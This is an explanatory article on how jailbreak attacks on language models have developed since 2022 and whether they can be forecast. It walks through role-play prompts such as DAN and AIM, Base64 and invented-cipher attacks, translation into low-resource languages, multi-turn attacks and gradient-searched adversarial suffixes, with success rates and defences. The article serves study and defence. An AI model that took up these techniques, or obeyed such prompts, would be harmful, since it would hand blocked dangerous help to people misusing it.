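# How jailbreak attacks on AI models have changed, and whether the next ones can be predicted

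## Jailbreaks, safeguards and what a forecast of attacks would have to say

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. The targets are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from enormous amounts of text, and some of what they learn, such as how malware works or how to culture a pathogen, is useful to people who mean harm. Developers therefore train the models to refuse certain requests and add further checks around the models themselves.

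Users have been getting past those safeguards since 2022. Attackers automated the search for working prompts, moved into languages and codes that safety training covers poorly, and later targeted models that browse the web and operate software. Whether anyone could have predicted these changes, and whether a prediction would have helped defenders, depends on what was predicted. For example, predicting that attacks will require more resources takes different evidence from predicting that attackers will try other languages.

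### What counts as a jailbreak

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 jailbreak attacks and opens with a simple one. The model declines a question about using commercial software without paying, but answers it when the user puts it in a story and asks for a reply in character. Another attack keeps the wording the same and changes only the settings that control how the model picks its next word.

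Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get the model to do something it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The victim is often the user. The attack works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart. The two attacks can overlap, since a hidden instruction may also ask for something the model would normally refuse.

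Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and whoever has them can retrain or edit the model until it stops refusing, without a clever prompt. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 272 studies of attacks and defences and treated such modification as a separate threat, because it needs far more control than a user of a hosted chatbot has. Modification also leaves less to forecast, because the developer cannot patch a copy on somebody else's computer.

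Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, separates minor jailbreaks, which only unlock requests the company was blocking out of caution, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. The UK government describes it as "a general way of getting round a model's safety rules". *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test by the safety research group FAR.AI, counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five fields, among them biology and cyberattack. That threshold is a choice, and a different one would yield a different number of universal jailbreaks from the same data.

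### One request through a defended system

Suppose a user wants help writing ransomware, knows that a plain request will fail, and disguises it.

An input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, checks the request first. It can miss intent that is not explicit in the text. Hong and colleagues describe how encodings, translation and code-like formats exploit the gap between what a large model can interpret and what a filter can detect. A user can also spread the request over many messages, each of which appears harmless when a filter checks it alone.

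If the classifier lets the request through, it reaches the model, which has had refusal training to make it decline harmful requests. This layer is weakest for kinds of requests that had few training examples, such as those in unusual formats. Models also normally choose their words with some randomness, so a request refused on one attempt may succeed on the next.

An output classifier then checks the answer. Its advantage is that it works on what the model produced, however odd the question was. But the answer can also be disguised, or look harmless out of context. If the model uses tools, the check may also come too late, because blocking a reply does not undo a command the model has already run.

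Account monitoring looks across conversations after they happen. It can find patterns that no single exchange reveals and can lead to a ban, but it cannot take back an answer the user has already copied. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreak attempts, pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. The company also gives some users access to models without the same output restrictions after checking their organisations by hand, a safeguard that depends on how good those checks are.

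Anthropic calls the combination "defense in depth". One input has to get past several different obstacles, and a disguise that gets a request past the filter may also make it unreadable to the model. Hong and colleagues saw this in Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model. It gave harmful answers to 55.2% of their test requests in plain form, but to only 24.8% on average across 16 attacks that reworked them. In some cases the model had failed to interpret the request. This protection may well disappear as models get better at reading disguised text.

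Each classifier also makes two kinds of error. It lets through some harmful requests or answers (false negatives) and blocks some harmless ones (false positives). Developers can reduce one kind of error by moving the boundary between what the classifier blocks and what it allows, but this increases the other. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic added a "safety margin" by blocking many requests that were probably benign, so that someone who got slightly past the boundary would still not reach anything dangerous. It later moved the boundary back in biology so that the classifier would block fewer legitimate questions.

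A safeguard that blocks everything stops every attack, so the share of attacks stopped means little without the share of harmless requests or replies that were also blocked. One filter that Hong and colleagues tested cut harmful answers under attack from 26.5% to 2.7% across six hosted models, but it also lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points. The filter was crude (it could block a reply just for containing no refusal phrase), so a good classifier should reduce accuracy much less.

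### How researchers measure success

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of forbidden requests, on which it obtains the blocked help. Anthropic, for example, reported that its first "Constitutional Classifiers" had cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. Hong and colleagues argue that such a rate describes a combination of five things, each with its own settings: the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of requests and the judge. The judge decides whether an answer counts as harmful, and in large studies it is nearly always another model or a simple rule.

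To see how much the judge matters, they had the same classifier twice score 100 saved answers that one attack had drawn from Qwen3-8B, another small open-weight model. The classifier marked 94% of the answers as harmful when it was given the attacker's full prompt as the description of the request, but only 10% when it was given the original plain request. A different judge that saw only the answers marked 44% as harmful. No human labelled the answers, so it is unclear which figure is closest to the truth. The same attack uses a helper model to write its prompts, and changing only the helper raised its success rate from 27% to 61%.

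Some of these errors occur because the judge looks only for refusal phrases. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into low-resource languages, those with little text available for training models, such as Zulu and Hmong. A judge of this kind scored the attack at 96.0%, while a model that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were put it at 2.7%. On one of the three models tested, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. Published success rates may therefore be unreliable evidence of when language attacks arrived.

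Hong and colleagues also name the query budget (how many times the attacker may try) and the decoding settings (how the model picks its words) as things that move a rate. Their own experiments fixed the decoding, with the randomness turned off, and did not vary the budget separately, so the size of these effects has to come from other work. For the budget, part of it is arithmetic. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

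chance of at least one success in *K* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each attempt at a jailbreak has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 attempts will succeed about 60% of the time, even though the attack itself is no better. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison in which one attack had 392 answers per request to choose from and its rival had one. The first attack's reported success rate was 89% and the second's was 31%. Even when attacks are allowed the same number of queries, their ranking can change with that number. In *Fair ASR* (2026), an attack that keeps resampling small random variations of a prompt overtook a more elaborate tree search once each could query the target 100 times.

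Temperature, the decoding setting that matters most here, controls how much randomness goes into each word. Chouldechova and colleagues varied it on Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta. With one attempt per request, the success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. With 49 attempts, it climbed as the temperature rose. More randomness had lowered the odds for many requests but raised others from practically zero to slightly above it, and repeated attempts can turn a slight chance into a success. They then sent Llama 2 the 160 forbidden requests from *JailbreakRadar* with no jailbreak, 50 times each at high temperature, and got at least one "successful" answer for 83% of them. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 88% on that model. The judges behind the two figures were not identical, and some of the requests were hardly forbidden (of ten under "political activities",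 only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy). Still, a new attack's success rate means little unless it beats that of plain repetition.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter metric than a single success. It counts a prompt only if it passes a repeated test, and success rates can fall sharply as the number of repetitions increases. The right standard depends on the attacker. Someone who needs one recipe once can fail many times first, provided that account monitoring does not detect the failures, but someone building a service on a jailbreak needs it to work nearly every time.

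Judges have false positives and false negatives of their own, and Chouldechova and colleagues give the effect for single attempts as a formula:

expected measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly counts × (1 − true rate))

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts successes on the first system and undercounts them on the second. For a well-defended system, most of the measured rate comes from failed attacks wrongly counted as successes. A judge that makes this mistake on 5% of failed attacks would report a 5% success rate even if every attack had failed. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a test of Claude models by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence,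 guarded against this by counting a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed.

A different measure is the time that expert red-teamers, who attack a system with permission, need to find a universal jailbreak. This better reflects the effort an attacker needs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. The time depends on both the attackers and the system they are attacking. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, puts it at about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and about five hours for others'.

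Timm and colleagues measured effort in dollars instead, and estimated that finding a universal jailbreak of xAI's Grok 4.5 by trying random combinations of known tricks would cost about $58. The method matters here too, since random search found 63 universal jailbreaks of that model in 1,000 tries, while combinations that experts had put together produced 385 in 500. For models where the search found no universal jailbreak, the cost estimate is only a lower bound.

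### Three kinds of forecast

A forecast that somebody will jailbreak a particular model is very likely to be right. The AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, and Anthropic considers a fully robust model probably impossible. A useful forecast must make a claim that could more easily turn out to be wrong, about the weakness an attack will exploit, the effort it will take or the response to it.

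A weakness forecast names what attackers will exploit next, and it is most useful when it names an attack family, a group of jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness. Predicting exact prompts is hopeless, because the 67 building blocks identified by Timm and colleagues combine into more than 100 million variants. A forecast that attackers will find new phrasings is too vague to be useful. Timm and colleagues expect well-known prompts to stop working as providers patch them, but they expect the underlying mechanism to carry over to new wording. A forecast might therefore say that by a given date somebody will publish an attack that succeeds by moving requests into a poorly covered language. A published attack would confirm it if the same requests failed in English and the answers were really harmful. The forecast would be refuted if the date passed and people had tried the idea without success,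 but it would remain unresolved if nobody had tried or nobody had published. The forecaster also has to commit beforehand to what would count as a match. Hong and colleagues let one attack carry several labels in their classification, and with categories that flexible, almost any new attack will seem afterwards to have been on the list.

An effort forecast is an estimate of how many hours, queries or dollars an attack will take. It has to specify the system, the field of misuse, the attacker's skill and access, and the judge, because each can change the result. For example, a forecast might be that ten experienced red-teamers will need a median of 20 to 60 hours to find a universal jailbreak for biology in a particular model. A median within that range would confirm the forecast, while a median of three hours would refute it. The forecast would also be refuted if most of the ten still hadn't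 found a jailbreak after 100 hours, even though the true median would be unknown. A defender can use such a forecast to judge whether attackers are likely to give up or go to a weaker provider, but would need a weakness forecast to help decide which training examples to collect.

A response forecast predicts how long it will take from the first public report of an attack family to the first documented defence against it. The forecast is right if a dated defence with a measured effect appears within the predicted interval, and wrong if none does. Both the start and the end of the interval can be hard to date. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, the US government acted on June 12, and on June 30 Anthropic announced a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Counting from June 12 gives 18 days, but the count could also start when Amazon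 first found the method or when the public first learned of it. The end date is uncertain too, because blocking one technique is less than defending against its whole family. Even if the forecast is right about when a defence arrives, an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of that defence, may get through the following week and leave the defender relying on monitoring and bans again.

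## 2022 and 2023: prompts written by hand, and the step into other languages and codes

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and its users were soon trading prompts that got past its refusals. The best known was DAN, short for "do anything now". It told the model to play a character with no rules and repeated several times that the character could ignore OpenAI's policies. Some versions added a game in which the character lost points for every refusal. People needed no technical skill to write a variant, and they could use an existing one just by copying and pasting it.

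### Role-play prompts and the sites that spread them

People shared the prompts on Reddit and in invitation-based communities on Discord, a chat service. One Reddit forum for jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in six months. Users of the website JailbreakChat voted on which prompts worked. The top-voted prompt, AIM ("always intelligent and Machiavellian"), sets up a story in which the model is meant to answer as an amoral chatbot. Several research groups tested models with AIM in 2023, so its results can be compared across models and months.

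Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, including 1,405 jailbreaks. Most people who posted jailbreaks were probably amateurs, since 632 of the 803 accounts posted only one. But 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. One Discord user posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

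Most jailbreaks did not last long. The researchers grouped them into 131 clusters of similarly worded prompts. About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts, and these circulated for an average of 42 days. The 11 larger clusters averaged 208 days, partly because people copy what works. The cluster around the original DAN prompt first appeared on Reddit on January 8, 2023, and stopped spreading after October.

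A developer who watched only public websites would have seen new prompts late, because jailbreaks reached those sites an average of 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. One cluster took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked each other to keep it off public platforms.

Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the larger clusters on six models, using 390 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's policy restricted. On GPT-3.5, the average prompt succeeded 69% of the time and the best one 99.8%. These figures overstate what the prompts added, because the model answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. For political lobbying, it answered 97% of the questions without a jailbreak and only 90% with one. Questions about illegal activity are a better test, because the model answered only 5% of them without a jailbreak. It answered 52% with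 the average jailbreak and all of them with the best one.

The prompts also grew longer during 2023, especially around the time of ChatGPT updates, but longer prompts were not significantly more successful.

### How developers patched them

Early patches targeted particular prompts. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) compares successive versions of DAN and attributes the older versions' lower success to OpenAI having begun to block known patterns. The newest version still worked in all 200 attempts.

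In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured the effect of updates by sending 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, with and without AIM. They labelled the replies by hand. The table gives the share of questions each version answered.

| Model and form of question | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain | 21% | 5% |
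| GPT-4, with AIM | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with AIM | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 became much harder to jailbreak this way and GPT-3.5 hardly changed, although attackers mostly targeted GPT-3.5. On FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website, about 90% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found were labeled as targeting GPT-3.5.

Better recognition of harmful requests may explain only part of GPT-4's improvement, because Chen and colleagues also found that the June version had become worse at following instructions in general. For example, it followed an instruction not to apologise or mention being an AI on 19% of sensitive questions, down from 74% in March. A role-play prompt is a long set of instructions, so a model that follows instructions less well will probably play the character less well.

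The jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' main test succeeded 69% of the time on the March version of GPT-3.5 and 67% on the June version, but only 10% on the version of November 6, 2023. The November version still answered about 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, so it had not become stricter about the questions themselves. It was probably reacting to the jailbreak text, because it refused even to work out 1 + 1 when the question came with one of the old prompts.

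Rewording a prompt easily gets around a safeguard of this kind. After the researchers changed 10% of the words, the best prompt's success rate rose from 48% to 86%. Separate filters helped little. OpenAI's own moderation tool, which checks the model's answers, cut the average success rate on the March version by 9 percentage points, and two other companies' tools cut it by 3 and 2 points.

Anthropic seems to have trained against role-play more broadly. It announced Claude v1.3 on April 18, 2023, as safer and less susceptible to attack. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt found in *Jailbroken* (2023) that AIM worked on 75% of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4 but on none of the same requests to Claude. Claude also refused a harmless question inside a role-play prompt, which suggests that it had learned to reject role-play prompts in general. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks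 the researchers counted still got a harmful answer from Claude.

### Two reasons why safety training fails

Wei and colleagues traced these failures to the way developers train models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous and varied collection. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests.

*Competing objectives* arise when being helpful conflicts with being safe. One of the researchers' attacks told the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model complies because the instruction looks harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. A refusal is then unlikely to follow, because in ordinary text people rarely refuse just after agreeing enthusiastically. The attack worked on 22% of the requests to GPT-4, but on only 6% when the researchers replaced the phrase with "Hello!". Another attack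 banned the usual wording of refusals and worked on 25%, and reversing its rules reduced that to zero. With 32 requests, each difference amounts to only a handful of answers, but the differences are all in the same direction. DAN exploits the same conflict through its many instructions about how to play the character.

*Mismatched generalisation* occurs when a model acquires abilities in pretraining that its safety training does not cover, because pretraining includes far more kinds of text. The paper's main example was Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 had probably learned to read Base64 in pretraining, but its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in that form. It could therefore follow such a request without having learned to refuse it.

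This explanation also predicts where attacks should work. As a rough approximation,

chance of a harmful answer ≈ chance that the model understands the request × chance that it fails to refuse a request it understands

A jailbreak works only if the model understands the request and does not refuse it. A good model understands nearly every request in English but refuses nearly every harmful one, while in a language it cannot read at all, it has no reason to refuse but cannot give a useful answer. Attacks should therefore work best in text that the model reads fairly well but that its safety training covers badly. Low-resource languages should fit this description once a model has learned enough of them, as should ciphers and unusual styles, because developers do most of their safety training in English. When these attacks fail, the cause should more often be a nonsensical reply than a refusal.

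The explanation also implies that more capable models will have new weaknesses, because they can read more kinds of text. Wei and colleagues noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a letter-substitution cipher, and suggested that GPT-5 might. They concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter has to decode a message before it can judge it.

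### Codes, styles and more capable models

Base64 fits the prediction well. In Wei and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 3% of the Base64 requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it could not read the request. The more capable GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% and no unclear ones. ROT13 showed the same limit in GPT-4, whose replies were unclear 62% of the time and harmful 16% of the time, and in Claude, whose replies were unclear 91% of the time.

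Style attacks support mismatched generalisation less clearly than codes do. Asking for an answer without long words worked on 22% of requests to GPT-4 and 25% to Claude, and asking for a poem worked on 12% with each. But Wei and colleagues attributed the result for long words to competing objectives, since banning them also rules out the formal language in which models usually refuse.

Combining tricks worked far better than using one. The strongest combination, which included Base64, succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4, and on 93% of 317 other requests that the researchers had not seen while designing it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this result with the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can still succeed together, because safety training did not cover the combination.

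*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (August 2023) gave further evidence that a code works only on a model that can read it. The paper also compared additional models, including Claude 2, Llama 2 and Falcon. Only Claude 2 could hold a conversation in ASCII, which represents characters as numbers, and none could use the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed distance along the alphabet.

Developers can add a known code to their safety training, and OpenAI may have done so with Base64. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested Base64 on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and it worked on one request out of 520. The requests differed from those behind the 34% figure, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the gap is very large.

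Huang, Li and Tang (2025), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, avoided that defence by teaching the model a new random code within the conversation and then sending the request in it. Developers could not have trained on that exact code. With up to 20 codes per request, they got harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 86% of 320 requests, compared with 21% for eleven older codes together. Human reviewers removed answers that an automated judge had wrongly marked as harmful, so a lenient judge is unlikely to explain the difference.

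Huang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable to this attack. Their success rates support that only in part:

| Model | Harmful answers obtained | Codes tried per request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82% | 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78% | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 40 |

The attack succeeded slightly less often on GPT-4o than on the smaller GPT-4o mini, and slightly less often on Claude 3 Opus than on the smaller Haiku. More capable models can learn harder codes, which gives attackers more codes to use, but they may also have had better safety training. The experiments that varied the difficulty of the code are stronger evidence for mismatched generalisation. On the two models tested this way, codes of middling difficulty worked best. With easier codes the model recognised the request and refused, and with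 harder ones it produced gibberish.

### Harmful requests in translation

Wei and colleagues had listed translation among the possible disguises but had not measured it across languages. Two groups measured it in October 2023. Yong and colleagues translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back. They labelled the replies by hand, with a separate category for unclear ones, such as those that only translated the request into English. The table below shows some of their results. Its final column divides the number of harmful replies by the number of clear ones.

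| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Harmful share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% | 49% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% | 47% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% | 14% |
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |

The Hmong results show why the two factors in the approximation need to be separated. Attacks in Hmong succeeded only 29% of the time, but GPT-4 refused just 5% of the requests. Most of the other failures were replies that made no sense or missed the point, so a later model with better Hmong and the same safety training could have been much easier to attack.

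The study's best-known figure is a 79% success rate, against less than 1% in English. The 79% includes every request that was answered in at least one of four low-resource languages, so it compares four attempts with one. A fairer comparison is with four high-resource languages, which together reached 11%, still far below 79%. The answers were also less useful than the 79% figure might suggest. A reply only had to engage with the request to count as a success, and answers obtained through AIM tended to be more detailed.

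Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages and released the result as the MultiJail dataset. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the requests in English, 3.6% in high-resource languages and 10.2% in low-resource ones. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 0.6%, 4.3% and 14.9%. GPT-4 labeled the answers, including its own, but its labels had agreed closely with those of human reviewers in a preliminary test on GPT-3.5's answers.

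These rates are far below those for Zulu and Scots Gaelic, mainly because the studies tested different languages. Both tested Bengali on the June version of GPT-4 and found similar rates, 12.7% for Deng and colleagues and 13.3% for Yong and colleagues. Deng and colleagues classed Bengali as low-resource, whereas Yong and colleagues put it in the middle group and also tested languages with much less text. Translation quality mattered little. When Deng and colleagues used machine translation instead of native speakers, GPT-3.5's average unsafe rate rose from 10.2% to 11.2%.

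They also attached AIM, in English, to the translated requests. This raised GPT-4's unsafe rate to an average of 41%, compared with 28% when the request was also in English. Translating AIM as well lowered GPT-3.5's average from 81% to 59%. The drop was largest in low-resource languages, where the model was probably worst at following long instructions.

AIM's success rate also varied between tests. On the June version of GPT-4, with requests in English, it succeeded 28% of the time in tests by Deng and colleagues, 31% in those by Chen and colleagues and 56% in those by Yong and colleagues. The fall from 78% to 31% between March and June is more reliable than any of these levels, because both figures come from the same questions and labelling method.

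### Whether the language gap has closed

Simply translating a harmful request now works poorly on many models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, sent 47 of the MultiJail requests to seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. English had the lowest rate on every model, but the sample was small and the differences between languages were not statistically significant.

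Marx and Dunaiski contrast these results with a rate of 83.49% for Swahili on GPT-3.5 in 2023. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the older figure must come from the test with AIM attached. With translation alone, Deng and colleagues found an average of 14.9% on that model across three low-resource languages, including Swahili and Bengali. Bengali was at 28.3%, so Swahili was at most about 16.5%.

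Attacks spread over several messages were much more effective, but not because of the language. In Marx and Dunaiski's automated test, these attacks succeeded 73% of the time in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Swahili, 49% in Zulu and 46% in Xhosa. Success was lowest where the machine translations were worst. Native speakers who corrected the opening message and adapted the conversation raised the rates for Zulu and Xhosa by about 12 percentage points each. English speakers also did better than the automated test, so some of that gain came from adapting to the model's replies.

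*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Korean prompts about national security and public safety drew less harmful content than English ones. Part of this difference came from the jailbreak wording, which may have worked less well in Korean. Without that wording, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open-source models gave more harmful content in Korean than in English. Far more text is available in Korean than in Zulu or Hmong, so the results are weak evidence about those languages.

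Other work from 2026 still finds a gap. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by how much text is available. Safety dropped sharply between the second and third tiers on every model tested. Inside the models, harmful requests in low-resource languages barely activated the part of the representation that leads to a refusal, although the refusal mechanism itself was intact. This is direct evidence for mismatched generalisation, which earlier researchers could only infer from the models' answers.

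*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research, also concludes that models remain more vulnerable in these languages, but its evidence includes the 79% figure for GPT-4 from 2023. The biggest developers have probably narrowed the gap for plain translated requests, at least for those resembling MultiJail, which has been public since 2023 and which they may have trained on. A larger gap probably remains for smaller developers, rarer languages and requests that mix languages or scripts.

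### What attackers kept using

Knowing which attacks can work does not show which ones people will choose. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students produced 1,364 conversations, and 185 succeeded. Role-play and fiction appeared in 51% of the conversations, more than any other family of techniques. DAN, by then more than two years old, succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations.

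Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of the seven families, at 9.4%, compared with 15.1% for role-play and fiction. Requests with no technique succeeded 6.4% of the time. The highest rate, 23.5%, came from ready-made text that other researchers had found by automated search. Giarrusso and colleagues counted this text separately from the seven families.

Mismatched generalisation predicts the low success rate for encoding, because a small model may not be able to read the codes. Codes may work better against large models, given Huang and colleagues' results. The rate also comes from only 13 successes in 139 conversations, and the category included misspellings and paraphrases as well as ciphers. Many conversations combined several techniques, so the rates for different families overlap. The popularity of role-play is clearer than these rates, and suggests that people with limited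 time start with what is familiar and easy to write.

### The dates

| Kind of attack | Explanation or prediction | First public attack | First documented defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | July 2023, after the attack | January 8, 2023, for the first DAN prompt in the data of Shen and colleagues | April 18, 2023, with Claude v1.3 |
| Codes | July 2023, after the attack | March 2023, with a Morse code jailbreak of GPT-4 | June 2023 version of GPT-4, on which Base64 almost always failed |
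| Low-resource languages | July 2023, before the systematic tests | October 2023 | October 2023, in an experiment by Deng and colleagues |

For role-play, the response time was 100 days if Claude v1.3 counts as the first defence. OpenAI had probably blocked some versions of DAN before then, but it did not publish dates. For codes, the response time was about three months, or about seven if measured to October, when Yong and colleagues published the Base64 result. In both cases, Wei and colleagues explained attacks that people had already found.

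Attacks in other languages are the best example of a successful prediction. The theory of mismatched generalisation appeared in July 2023, and the two translation studies confirmed it three months later. Yong and colleagues said they published the attack in full partly because anyone who knew the theory would eventually have discovered it. However, the prediction was broad and did not include which languages would work or how often. People had also already tried jailbreaks that mixed languages.

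A defence against translated requests appeared in the same month as the attack, but only as an experiment. Deng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 500 examples in ten languages, which reduced its unsafe rate on translated requests from 10.2% to 4.0%. They tested it only on languages used in that training, and a larger share of safety examples made the model less useful on ordinary questions. OpenAI's users did not receive the retrained model.

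The October results do not show that OpenAI ignored the warning, because both groups attacked the June version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released before the July paper came out. Wei and colleagues had, however, shared preliminary findings with the company in advance. Developers have not said when they extended their safety training to more languages, so the response time for the models people actually used could be between a few months and more than two years.

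## Mid-2023 to 2024: attacks found by automated search

Until mid-2023, someone had to think of each jailbreak and write it out. In July 2023, researchers showed that a program could find jailbreaks that worked on several companies' models. Developers had reason to expect this, because researchers had been using automated search to attack other neural networks for a decade.

### The precedent

In 2013, researchers found that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels very slightly. They calculated the changes using the network's gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. A program can use these gradients to adjust the picture step by step until the classifier mislabels it. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Examples made for one network often work on others, and defences against them have often failed.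 In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting them.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) automated the testing of chatbots nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers used DeepMind's model Gopher to write questions for a chatbot version of the same model, and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The researchers then trained the question-writing model by rewarding it when its questions drew offensive replies, which raised the rate to over 40%. By then the questions were repetitive, and 78% contained the word "invisible".

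These were not yet jailbreaks, since the chatbot had no refusal training to get past. But Perez and colleagues warned that outsiders could attack commercial models the same way on a large scale. They expected developers to have some advantages, such as limiting how many queries an outsider can send and being able to fix weaknesses before release. They doubted that keeping a model's details secret would help much, because an attacker can develop the attack on another model, especially one trained to make similar predictions.

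In June 2023 it seemed possible that text was an exception. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, but there is nothing halfway between two words, so a program cannot simply follow the gradients. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried two existing search methods for text. The better one made GPT-2, an old model without safety training, produce chosen toxic words 84% of the time, but it succeeded only 8% of the time on Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot with some safety training.

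Carlini and colleagues did not conclude that Vicuna was robust. They also built test cases for which they had already found a working attack by brute force, and the search methods missed those attacks too. Attacks through images worked easily on models that accept image input. The researchers therefore conjectured that better search methods would break text-only models too, and a paper published the next month confirmed this. Two of them also co-wrote that paper, so they may have known more than an outside forecaster would.

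### Search with gradients

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the harmful request unchanged and searched for a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to put after it. The search looked for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing and restating the request. It tried to minimise

loss = −log *p*(agreeing opening | request + suffix)

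where *p* is the probability the model gives to that opening. As in Wei and colleagues' hand-written attack, a model that starts by agreeing rarely goes on to refuse. The opening has to restate the request, because otherwise the search might find a suffix that just changes the subject to something harmless.

For text, the gradients give only a rough idea of which replacement tokens would help, so the program tests a batch of promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. With 512 candidates in each of 500 rounds, finding a suffix takes about 256,000 evaluations of the model. Computing gradients requires the model's parameters, so an outsider can run the search only on open-weight models.

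The researchers optimized each suffix against the total loss over 25 requests and found suffixes that worked on many others. On 100 new requests, one suffix succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and another succeeded 84% of the time on Llama 2. AutoPrompt, a search method from 2020, also reached 98% on Vicuna when given the same objective, but only 35% on Llama 2. Earlier work had therefore lacked more than a better search method. Zou and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers had concentrated on fooling text classifiers, where gibberish that causes an error proves little, and that models had only recently become capable enough to make this kind of attack worth attempting.

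They then copied suffixes found on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open-weight model, into prompts for hosted models whose parameters they did not have. The table gives success rates on 388 requests.

| Target | Request alone | Best single short suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
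| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

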